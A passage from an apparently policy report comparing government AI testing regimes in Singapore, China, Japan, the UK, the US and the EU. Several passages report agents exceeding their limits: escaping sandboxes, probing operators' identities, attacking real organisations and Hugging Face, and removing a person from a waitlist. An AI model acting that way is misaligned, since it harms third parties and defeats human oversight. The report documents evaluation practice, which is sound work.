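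The deployers chose which risks to examine. They most often chose inaccuracy (15 applications), followed by unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use case (nine each). They examined unfair bias in only five applications, including a tool for screening job candidates, where bias has legal consequences.

Ready-made benchmarks were little use for most of these concerns. Public benchmarks can show whether a chatbot produces hate speech, and the testing firm AIDX used some for that kind of check on a Singaporean health assistant. But they don't contain questions and answers about one bank's internal policies. The AI Verify Foundation reports that testers simulated unusual situations for ten applications, created application-specific test data for nine and used adversarial red teaming on seven.

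Thirteen of the 17 participants called making such data a challenge. For Tookitaki, which sells anti-money-laundering software, the testing firm Resaro assembled 400 samples: 200 in English, 100 in Mandarin and 100 with deliberate errors such as missing values. Resaro then extracted facts from the software's summaries and checked the amounts, dates and names against the known answers.

Changi General Hospital's test is a good example of testing an application's intermediate steps. The hospital's software summarises medical reports and recommends how often to monitor each patient. The testing firm Softserve first tested the final output, then added two checks. It compared the facts the software extracted with an expert's version, and ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines to see whether they led to the same recommendation. Ordinary code could do both checks, so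 Softserve relied less on a model judge.

Model judges were still common. In one place, the Foundation's report lists 14 applications that used them and 13 that used human review, and in another it reverses the two figures. Either way, most testers used both.

The pilot provides good evidence of what testers do in practice but little evidence of how well their testing works. IMDA and the Foundation did not ask for the test results, so the report does not show how many applications failed or whether the tests predicted later problems. Most testers used only a few hundred test cases. Many projects took 50–100 hours of work over two to four weeks, which may be easier for a bank to spare than for a small charity.

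In July 2025 the pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Projects last up to three months and end with a published case study, according to *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database. Test results remain confidential unless the participants agree to share them. IMDA's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) says the programme offers no certification and participants can refuse to have a regulator involved. These terms probably attract more companies, but they also keep the most useful evidence private.

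### National pass marks in China

China's standard GB/T 45654-2025 took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers generative services for the public, particularly those that could shape public opinion, and supports the system under which providers register these services with the authorities. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of the standard.

The main requirement is that at least 90% of the model's sampled outputs contain none of 31 listed risks. These include discrimination, privacy violations and commercial wrongdoing, but also political content such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system. Testers elsewhere would therefore not always classify the same answers as safe.

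An appendix of reference methods describes how to test this:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that could draw out any of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for human review and 1,000 for automated review | At least 90% safe in each review |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

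Providers have to update all three banks at least once a month. Requiring both human and automated review is a useful precaution, because a faulty classifier alone can't pass a model. The third bank stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything. It has to include questions on China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a model can't avoid these subjects.

The 90% figure in China's standard and the 95% default in Litmus measure different things. Litmus tests the whole application, while China's standard defines model-generated content as what the model produces before any further processing. A filter may therefore stop some of the bad outputs counted under China's standard before users see them.

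A more serious problem is that the pass mark combines all 31 risks. The bank needs only 50 questions on promoting terrorism or extremism. In a bank of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model could fail every one, lose 2.5 percentage points and still pass. Singapore's kit has no national pass mark but is stricter here, since it allows no failures on known content of this kind.

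CSET notes that fierce competition and rapid model releases in China make it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures.

### Japan's guide and tool

The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide lists ten aspects of a language-model system to evaluate, including harmful output, fairness, privacy and robustness. For each aspect, the guide describes a desired state instead of a score. For harmful output, the desired state is that the system can control what it says about subjects such as terrorism and crime, but the guide gives no figure for how often the system may fail.

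The guide's example questions also include whether the system holds back a harmful answer when a text and an image are harmless separately but harmful together. The current version, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), adds items for agents. It says the managers who develop or provide a system should do most of the evaluation, repeatedly, and recommends outside experts where independence matters.

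In September 2025 the Japan AI Safety Institute released free software for running these evaluations. It then set up a task force with companies including NTT, Fujitsu and Microsoft, whose members tried the software and reported problems. The Institute's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition)* (2026) says the ready-made datasets did not cover enough uses. It also proposes comparing the verdicts of several model judges, which would reduce the effect of errors specific to one judge but not of errors they all share.

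Not all the companies welcomed the freedom to set their own thresholds. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute, the lack of clear thresholds leaves practitioners unsure of their decisions and can delay adoption of generative AI. The task force suggests minimum standards for each type of risk, along with higher recommended standards. Experts it interviewed also wanted companies to be able to use their test results as evidence of due diligence.

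## How do government institutes test frontier models?

The Singaporean and Japanese tools help companies test their own products. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, have their own staff test the newest models, sometimes before release. Much of their work concerns abilities that could threaten national security, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a chemical weapon. UK AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

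### Access agreements

The public version of a model may refuse dangerous requests that it could carry out, so testing that version can understate the model's abilities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* explains that developers therefore often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none. That announcement, from 5 May 2026, covers new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

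Such agreements give CAISI privileged access to models before and after release, and CAISI shares its results with the developer in confidence (NIST, March 2026). The developer also waives its terms of service, so testers can jailbreak the model (get round its safeguards) without breaking a contract. The May agreements also support testing in classified environments. Experts from other parts of government, including the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy, can take part through a task force that CAISI chairs.

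By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Confidentiality probably makes developers more willing to hand over such models, but it also means outsiders can't tell how many of the evaluations found a serious problem or what the developers did about it. NIST describes any resulting product improvements as voluntary, and its announcement mentions no power to delay a release.

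The British arrangements are also voluntary. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists collaborations with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In late 2024 the British and American institutes published joint pre-deployment tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1.

CAISI gets access to private benchmarks through a different kind of agreement, made with research groups and testing companies such as METR, RAND and Scale AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the first product of the Scale agreement, DualChem, a benchmark that should help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. The centre's initials had changed to CAISSI by October 2026, as the headline shows.

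### How Inspect runs a test

UK AISI runs many of its tests on Inspect, a free software library it released on 10 May 2024. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) calls Inspect the first AI safety evaluations platform that a state-backed body has released for wider use.

A test in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset holds the tasks, the solver determines how the model attempts them, and the scorer marks the results. A test of an agent usually needs a sandbox as well. Inspect records each run in a log.

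Suppose a benefits office wants to know how reliably a model can process letters about rent increases. It could set up the test like this:

1. The dataset contains 20 invented letters. Each comes with an instruction to update the claim and pay the difference, and with a target, the correct payment. One claimant's rent has gone up from £610 to £655, so the target is £45.
2. The solver gives the model the letter and a set of tools for searching the database and making a payment. The model chooses a tool, sees what it returns and chooses again, until it finishes or reaches a limit that the tester has set.
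3. The sandbox contains the office's software and a database of invented claimants. Every run starts with a fresh copy, so a payment from one run can't affect the next.
4. The scorer is a short program that inspects the database afterwards. A run passes if there is exactly one correct payment and the agent has opened nobody else's file.
5. The log keeps the transcript and the scores.

In one run, the agent reports that it has paid the claimant £45. The scorer fails the run because the database contains two £45 payments. The log shows that the first payment was slow to go through and the agent tried again. A scorer that checked only the agent's final message would have passed the run.

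To compare another model, the tester changes only the model's name. Cyber tests use the same parts. In a "capture-the-flag" challenge, the sandbox contains a vulnerable computer and the scorer checks whether the model has found text hidden on it. A model judge can score free-text answers, but it has the same weaknesses as the judges in Singapore's tools.

Inspect is used well beyond the British government. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that more than 240 people have contributed code and that a companion collection contains over 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research, a British testing group, dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, and METR built its testing platform on top of it. NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how CAISI used Inspect to build a system in which language models read transcripts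 for signs of cheating. A common tool makes it easier for one group to repeat another's test, but a fault in the tool could affect every group that uses it.

### The Engineering Playbook

A testing team that uses Inspect also needs secure computers, money for calls to the models and a record of who made each call. On 18 June 2026, UK AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the rest of its testing infrastructure, with links to any code it has released.

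The Playbook has five layers. "Evaluate" covers Inspect. "Isolate" explains how to match the strength of the sandbox to the danger of the test. "Connect" routes researchers' calls to companies' models through a checkpoint, so that the organisation can audit the calls and control costs. "Run" is the researcher's working environment, including data and computing power. "Scale" is for hosting the largest open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on supercomputers. A small team could adopt one layer without the others. Most deployers that rent a model from a supplier would not need "Scale".

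Isolation has proved difficult even for UK AISI. In April 2026 it reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of the human operators and part of the research timeline. Later that year it disclosed a more serious incident, in which agents in a routine cyber evaluation took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". A follow-up examined why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which targets software or suppliers that other organisations depend on. UK AISI announced security changes on 1 October and said work remained. The Playbook came out before those changes, so anyone copying its isolation layer should check for later updates.

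### How certain is a score?

Suppose the benefits office runs each of its 20 letters five times and the agent passes 83 of the 100 runs. If every run were independent, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either way. But the agent passes all five runs on 16 of the letters, three of the five on another letter, and none on the last three. Runs of the same letter mostly give the same result, and a calculation that takes this into account gives a margin of about 16 points. To narrow it much, the office needs to test more letters rather than repeat the same ones.

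UK AISI released a statistical package called HiBayES in 2025 for nested results like these. NIST's AI 800-3 addresses the same problem with generalised linear mixed models. In a simple version, the chance p that a model answers question i correctly depends on two quantities:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = a + bᵢ

In the formula, a is the model's ability and bᵢ is how easy the question is. Fitting the formula to many results separates the model's ability from the questions' easiness. It also lets an evaluator estimate "generalised accuracy", the score to expect on a wider set of similar questions than the benchmark contains. NIST adds that the method shows how difficult each question is and how much each source of variation contributes to the results.

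NIST tried this on three common benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and gained precision "in many cases". The gain depends on the formula describing the data reasonably well, which is harder to check when a benchmark has only a few dozen tasks, as many agent tests do.

Repeated runs also cost money. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* says some frontier evaluations need hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Many runs add little information. If an agent passes the same task 50 times out of 50, a simple Bayesian calculation puts its true success rate between about 93% and 100%. If it passes 25 times out of 50, the range is wider, roughly 37% to 63%, so further runs would be more useful.

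Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* presents optstop, a free tool that applies this idea while a test is running. It tracks the credible interval, the range in which the true score probably lies, for single tasks and for groups of tasks. It stops sampling when the interval is narrow enough or has stopped changing; otherwise, the test runs to its planned end.

Stopping early is risky when success is rare but serious, as with a sandbox escape, because a short test will probably miss it. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore requires more data.

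UK AISI tested optstop with three types of score (pass or fail, ratings and percentages) and at three levels of performance. In these tests, optstop saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the estimated scores. UK AISI acknowledges that the percentage would be lower if the evaluator had planned fewer runs. The public benchmarks it names, such as MATH and WritingBench, are also much shorter than the agent tests for which savings matter most. A cautious evaluator can start in "shadow mode", in which the full test goes ahead and optstop reports where it would have stopped.

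Inspect supports adaptive testing. UK AISI's *Early Stopping* explains how an evaluator can skip the remaining repeats of a question once the answers are consistently right or wrong. Another of the institute's statistical methods measures how reliable a model judge is during the study that uses it.

### A joint test of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, before anyone could download the model, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of its cyber abilities. The results are in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the agency updated in August.

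The first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target.

The second test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the path. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

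| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (best open-weight model in June 2026) | Most cyber-capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | – |
| Tasks reaching arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the network | 1 of 10 | – | 6 or 7 of 10 |

The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 was significantly behind the leading models but ahead of GLM-5.2. They also found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap to the leading models is large on both tests, so the ranking is probably right. The success rate on the network is much less certain, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%.

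The institutes also place models on a general scale of cyber ability, where a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points lower has odds of one to ten, or about a 9% chance. Kimi K3's position on this scale has a wider margin of error than the others because it is based only on ExploitBench. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited the institutes to a small selection of tests.

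The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack. The institutes had also switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. A criminal using the public versions would face those safeguards, so Kimi K3's disadvantage would be smaller in practice than in the test. Because the test limited tokens, the results could also understate what any of the models can do with more tokens.

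### NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks

CAISI has drawn on this kind of work to advise other evaluators. It released the first public draft of its guide to automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The guide still appears to be a draft as of December 2026, but NAAIMES (2026), the international network of AI institutes, already refers readers to it for advice on testing agents.

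NIST's draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and then analysing and reporting the results. Its main recommendations, as summarised in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026), are that evaluators should write down what they want to measure, how they will use the result, and whether the benchmark measures that thing directly or is only a proxy for it. For a council choosing a benefits chatbot, for example, a benchmark of general reading comprehension would be a proxy at best.

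CAISI considers it important to decide whether a model should have internet access during testing, since it may find the answers to a public benchmark online. Evaluators should report confidence intervals and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. CAISI considers automated benchmarks most suitable when tasks are structured, stable and easy to verify. They are less suitable for subjective questions and tasks in which people interact with the system, which make up a large share of what public services would use a chatbot for.

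Researchers at Princeton commented that accuracy is "necessary but insufficient" as an objective and asked NIST to give reliability more weight. An average score doesn't distinguish between two chatbots that each answer 80% of questions correctly but differ in how consistent they are. If a chatbot gets the same questions right every time, its owner can find the weak subjects and send those questions to staff. A chatbot that fails on different questions each day is much harder to manage.

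In November 2026 CAISI asked for comments on draft guidance for measuring uplift, the extent to which AI helps people do something they could not otherwise do as well (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

### ARIA and its measurement trees

A separate part of NIST, the Information Technology Laboratory, tests finished applications with real users. Its programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), has run one pilot. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks: discussing a TV series without spoilers, planning meals and planning trips.

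NIST chose these tasks as safe substitutes for more serious risks. A TV spoiler stands in for private or dangerous information that an application should withhold. A meal plan that ignores a nut allergy stands in for failures of personalisation, such as harmful bias. An invented landmark stands in for a model's confident false statements. It is still unclear whether an application that withholds spoilers would also withhold medical records.

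NIST tested applications at three levels. In model testing, an engineer sent a short script of fixed prompts, such as a request for a July 4th barbecue recipe suitable for someone with coeliac disease. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used the application normally, then filled in a questionnaire. An application could fail by giving out forbidden information or withholding permitted information.

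People made all the judgements, without a model judge. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. Seven annotators also reviewed 508 dialogues and sometimes found it hard to recognise a failure. In one set of 741 judgements on whether an application had broken its rules, NIST recorded 185 "yes", 445 "no" and 111 "unable to determine".

NIST combines the results using a measurement tree. The individual answers are at the bottom, and each node above them summarises the nodes beneath it with a chosen function, such as an average or a maximum. The pilot converted everything to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher numbers mean greater risk.

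For example, annotators assessed the meal planner's replies to the scripted prompts on five questions, and the average scores were 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95. The mean of these, 6.30, is the model testing score. In field testing, the annotators' score was 3.56 and the users' own score was 2.03, for a mean of 2.80. The overall score is the highest of the scores from the three levels of testing.

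| | Trip planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall (highest of the three) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The meal planner's overall score therefore comes entirely from a few scripted prompts, although its users were fairly satisfied. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed errors that the annotators noticed, or that the script was unlike normal use. Taking the mean of the three levels instead of the maximum would have lowered the score to 4.16. Readers can see this choice in the tree and disagree with it, which is harder with a single figure such as India's Fairness Score.

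According to Greenberg and colleagues, one tree can rank above another only if both have the same structure and functions and the better system scores at least as well at every node. If one system does better with scripted prompts and the other with real users, neither ranks higher. The pilot does not rank models because the applications did different tasks and NIST has not yet found a way to carry margins of error up the tree. Recruiting testers and annotators takes time and money, so such a tree would be hard to update for every new model.

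### AITE and its hidden data

A public benchmark loses value once its questions appear in a model's training data. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched on 24 July 2026, keeps its test questions secret. Data providers submit an unpublished dataset and a task, and model providers submit models. According to NIST's road map (NIST, 2026), the institute runs the tests in a closed environment, then publishes each model's score with a measure of uncertainty.

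NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the first three tests. In each one, the model receives text and an image and answers in text.

| Test | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots, tiny structures that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost, which combines missed events and false alarms |

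NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually, but it started with these three and results for one example, an open-source model from autumn 2025. AITE therefore doesn't yet provide information about the frontier. NIST's *FAQs* warns that scores on these tasks should not be expected to predict performance on new ones. Because the questions are secret, outside researchers can't check them for mistakes.

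### Testing without certification

None of these American programmes certifies products. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes that ARIA is not a certification programme, and NIST says that AITE results do not endorse a product. NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document* adds that the agency doesn't tell outside evaluators which metrics to use or set thresholds, so a company with a poor ARIA score has not failed a test.

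The institutes also do little testing for ordinary deployers, such as banks, hospitals and councils. UK AISI's red teaming of GOV.UK Chat was an exception, but that is a national service owned by the government. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies, and in March 2026 NIST was talking to healthcare, education and finance organisations about what stops them adopting AI. A council that wants to know whether its chatbot gives correct advice on housing benefit still has to write the questions and run the test itself, though it can use Inspect to do so.

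## How far behind are regulators' toolkits, and why?

Singapore published its first test software for chatbots 18 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a guide to testing agents 8 to 20 months after agents came into wide use. The UK has been quicker, and the US has mostly been slower. India's telecoms standards body has only proposals for generative AI, and the EU has not finished a technical test standard under its AI Act for any kind of system.

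### From release to test

These intervals depend on the start date chosen. For chatbots, the obvious date is 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. For products that other companies build on language models, a reasonable date is March 2023, when OpenAI began selling access to the model behind ChatGPT.

Agents have no launch date, but *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo* (2026) helps date their spread. Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, recalled that nobody was talking about agents at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 and that they had barely entered the conversation at the Paris summit in February 2025. By her speech in February 2026 they had "taken off", so they came into wide use at some point between the Paris summit and her speech.

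The table counts software and written methods that public bodies have published for others to use, including drafts.

| | Chatbot (from November 2022) | Language-model application (from March 2023) | Agent (from February 2025 – February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Project Moonshot, May 2024: 18 months | Starter Kit draft, May 2025: 27 months | Agent Starter Kit, October 2026: 8–20 months |
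| UK | Inspect, May 2024: 17 months | Inspect, May 2024: 14 months | Inspect, May 2024: no lag |
| US | NIST AI 800-2 draft, January 2026: 38 months | ARIA pilot report, 2025: 22–34 months | NIST AI 800-2 draft, January 2026: under 12 months |
| India | Proposals only | Proposals only | None |
| EU | No harmonised standard | No harmonised standard | No harmonised standard |

The UK's figures would look worse to a council or a hospital, because Inspect runs tests but users still have to write most of them. Singapore's Starter Kit, which sets out what a company should test and how, took longer to produce. The draft was announced on 29 May 2025 (PR Newswire, 2025), and version 1.0 followed in January 2026, almost three years after the first products of this kind. Moonshot could already connect to an application in 2024, but it relied mainly on general benchmarks.

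The American entry for agents is also generous, because NIST AI 800-2 is still a draft.

A regulator could reasonably argue for measuring the lag from when public services, rather than consumers, begin to rely on a technology. Much of the lag then disappears. GOV.UK Chat opened to the public two years after Inspect was released. Singapore released its agent kit a week after CNA published *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) on 7 October 2026, so the government was still trying agents out when it issued the guidance. But regulators also oversee banks, shops and employers, which don't wait for the government to adopt a technology first.

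Assurance tools took longer to arrive for predictive models than for any of these systems. The American defendants in the COMPAS dataset received their risk scores in 2013 and 2014, at least eight years before Singapore launched AI Verify. The lag is shorter for newer systems, but they also change faster.

### Singapore's agent kit

Singapore launched a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), said that IMDA was also developing guidelines for testing agents. IMDA has since published them as the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, announced the kit on 14 October, less than nine months after the framework's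 launch.

The kit has four steps, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026): identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, then keep monitoring and retesting. Testers examine both the final result and what the agent did during the task, such as which tools and data it used and whether it stayed within its permissions.

AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* describes independent testers examining real agentic applications through the Global AI Assurance Sandbox before the kit came out. IMDA drew on that work, on Singapore's AI Safety Institute and on more than 20 companies, much as it had drawn on a pilot for the earlier Starter Kit. This keeps the guidance practical but delays it, because somebody has to deploy and test the systems first.

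AI agents caused several incidents in the meantime. In one that Chee lists, an agent booking a gym class in Australia found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. Meta's Muse agent gave a Canadian seller's home address to a buyer and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped their testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a repository of AI software.

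If Singapore had released its kit earlier, the kit might have helped with the gym and home address incidents, since in both an agent misused access it had for an ordinary task. It would probably have done little about the Hugging Face breach, because those agents were in OpenAI's own testing environment and Singapore wrote the kit for organisations that deploy agents.

### Tests tied to tables

Part of the lag is technical. AI Verify's first tests suited tabular data and could not handle language models. AI Verify Foundation had designed the software to accept plugins from outside developers, which might have been a way to extend it, but Singapore built Moonshot as a separate tool. A plugin can easily add a new metric, but most of the existing tests could not measure anything in free text.

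India is more constrained, because people must agree on an ideal value for each new text metric before the standard's Fairness Score can include it.

Older open-source libraries may also have contributed to the lag. AI Verify drew on SHAP and AI Fairness 360, which are several years older than ChatGPT and suit models that classify cases or predict numbers. A government that adopts such a library saves months of programming but inherits its assumptions about data.

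Borrowing is a weak general explanation for the lag, because it has also helped governments catch up. A regulator that reuses other people's work will be about as up to date as the work it chooses. Moonshot relies heavily on public benchmarks such as MMLU, and CAISI used the UK's Inspect to build its system for detecting cheating.

The first toolkits stopped at predictive models because they depended on tabular data. That dependence doesn't account for the delay in replacing them, since Singapore started afresh with Moonshot and still needed 18 months.

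### The EU's late standards

The EU shows how long formal standards can take. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirements once the EU has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal. The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk AI.

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the missed deadlines. The later dates come from the standards bodies, the amending law (European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

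| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | With that deadline missed, the Commission extends it to August 2025, which the standards bodies also miss |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC announce a faster procedure |
| 8 July 2026 | The EU amends the AI Act and postpones its high-risk rules |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the first standard, EN 18286 |
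| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 takes legal effect |
| 2 December 2027 | The rules start to apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | The rules start to apply to high-risk AI in regulated products |

The first of these application dates was originally 2 August 2026, so the delay is 16 months. The rules for regulated products were delayed by a year. The European Parliament and Council cited the late standards and the late appointment of national authorities among the reasons.

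The only standard in force, EN 18286, took 41 months from the Commission's request and contains no technical test for a chatbot or any other system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management standard, which covers how a provider organises its work. An assessor would probably check most of it from documents.

*AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists the European standards still in draft in July 2026, including those on risk management, bias, cybersecurity and the accuracy of computer vision. By then Europe already had a published standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists.

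International committees have made more progress with predictive models, as their 2024 specification on bias shows. The same data sheet lists guidance on generative AI's risks and output quality as still in development. None of the major standards it lists mentions agents in its title.

Standards take this long because so many people have to agree. A draft goes to national standards bodies, which collect comments from their members. In a 2025 presentation, CEN-CENELEC asked those bodies to ensure their comments reflected a national consensus and to support newly appointed experts. Under the normal procedure, a draft that passes this consultation then goes to a formal vote.

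The faster procedure removes that vote if the consultation goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary, and says comments from the consultation will have to wait for the next version. A standard could therefore take effect with a known fault. The change may have saved some months, but by October 2026 it had led to only one standard with legal effect.

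Singapore moved faster because it didn't need this kind of agreement. Its consultation on the first Starter Kit ran until 25 June 2025, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*, which gave companies about four weeks to comment. IMDA could then decide on its own what to change. The kit is voluntary, which probably made companies less inclined to dispute its wording in detail.

The US offers a closer comparison because the same centre, CAISI, both tests models and works on guidance. CAISI has completed dozens of evaluations, yet NIST has released its advice on benchmarks and on measuring uplift only as drafts. The centre's staff clearly know how to test a frontier model, but turning that knowledge into guidance for others has taken longer.

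Slow consensus is therefore a strong explanation for only part of the EU's position. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems, many of them predictive, and the standard on bias isn't ready even for those. By October 2026, it had not requested standards for general-purpose models such as GPT, according to European Parliament Research. Instead, it refers companies to a code of practice, which doesn't carry the same presumption of compliance as standards do.

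Singapore is now taking its own testing methods into the slower process of international standardisation. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a proposed standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarks and red teaming for generative AI. The standard could let companies in many countries compare results, and they can already use the Starter Kit in the meantime.

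### Access, staff and mandates

Governments can evidently test new models quickly. UK AISI began testing frontier models about a year after ChatGPT came out, and has tested some before their release. But it had technical staff, computing power, access to models and a mandate to study the frontier all at the same time, so its record can't show which of these mattered most.

An outside tester can't examine an unreleased model, or one without its safeguards, unless the developer agrees. This is true even in the US, where most of the leading developers are based. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House settled on a voluntary framework in August 2026, weeks after rogue agents breached several companies. A regulator in a smaller country has less to offer a developer in return for early access.

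Lack of access doesn't explain why tests for ordinary products are missing, however. Anyone with an account can send questions to a chatbot and mark the answers, and a company can let a tester into its own application. The EU has stronger legal powers than the UK institute, which relies on voluntary agreements. The European Parliament and Council's amending law covers information requests and on-site inspections by the Commission's AI Office. Yet the UK had test software in 2024, and the EU still has no test standard.

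**Staff and computing power.** Frontier evaluations can be expensive to run, and the people who can design them are in demand at the companies they would be testing. EU lawmakers evidently saw this risk, as their 2026 amendments call on the Commission to give the AI Office enough money, equipment and permanent technical experts, subject to the usual budget process.

Singapore has tried to make outside expertise easier to find through an accreditation programme for AI testers. It named the first five companies in October 2026. AsiaOne reports that accreditation lasts a year and covers specific skills, so an accredited firm may not be able to test every kind of system.

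A shortage of staff and computing power probably limits frontier testing, but it is a less convincing reason for the lack of a chatbot guide. Many projects in Singapore's pilot needed only 50–100 hours of work, which most regulators could spare. A firmer conclusion would require staff numbers and budgets for comparable teams in each country.

Most toolkits come from bodies whose mandate is to help or supervise organisations that use AI. MDDI, for instance, aims its agent framework at organisations that want to deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Such a body has little reason to find out whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power station.

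Under EU law, the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, as well as many of the systems that a developer builds on its own model. National authorities supervise most other deployers. A national authority's toolkit could therefore be excellent for local hospitals and still not cover frontier models.

Regulators' mandates best explain why ordinary toolkits don't test for dangerous capabilities. But those mandates don't justify the lack of tests for chatbots and agents, because hospitals and banks use those systems too.

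Regulators also don't yet know all the ways agents can fail. Fintech News Singapore quotes Teo as saying that the errors and risks of agents are "honestly not completely well understood". She noted that most existing risk frameworks assume a person is involved in each decision. NAAIMES left agents out of its July 2026 guide. UK AISI could test them earlier because its questions were narrower, such as whether an agent could break into a simulated network, while a general guide also has to work for businesses such as travel agencies.

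### Is some of the lag sensible?

Predictive models still make or influence many of the decisions that matter most to people. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples of high-risk AI. The EU's 2026 amendments add the example of risk-scoring tools for public permits and licences, which, if biased, can shut some groups out of a service. The Dutch benefits scandal involved this kind of scoring, and DWP still uses it for Universal Credit advances. A regulator with one small team in 2022 had good reasons to start with predictive models.

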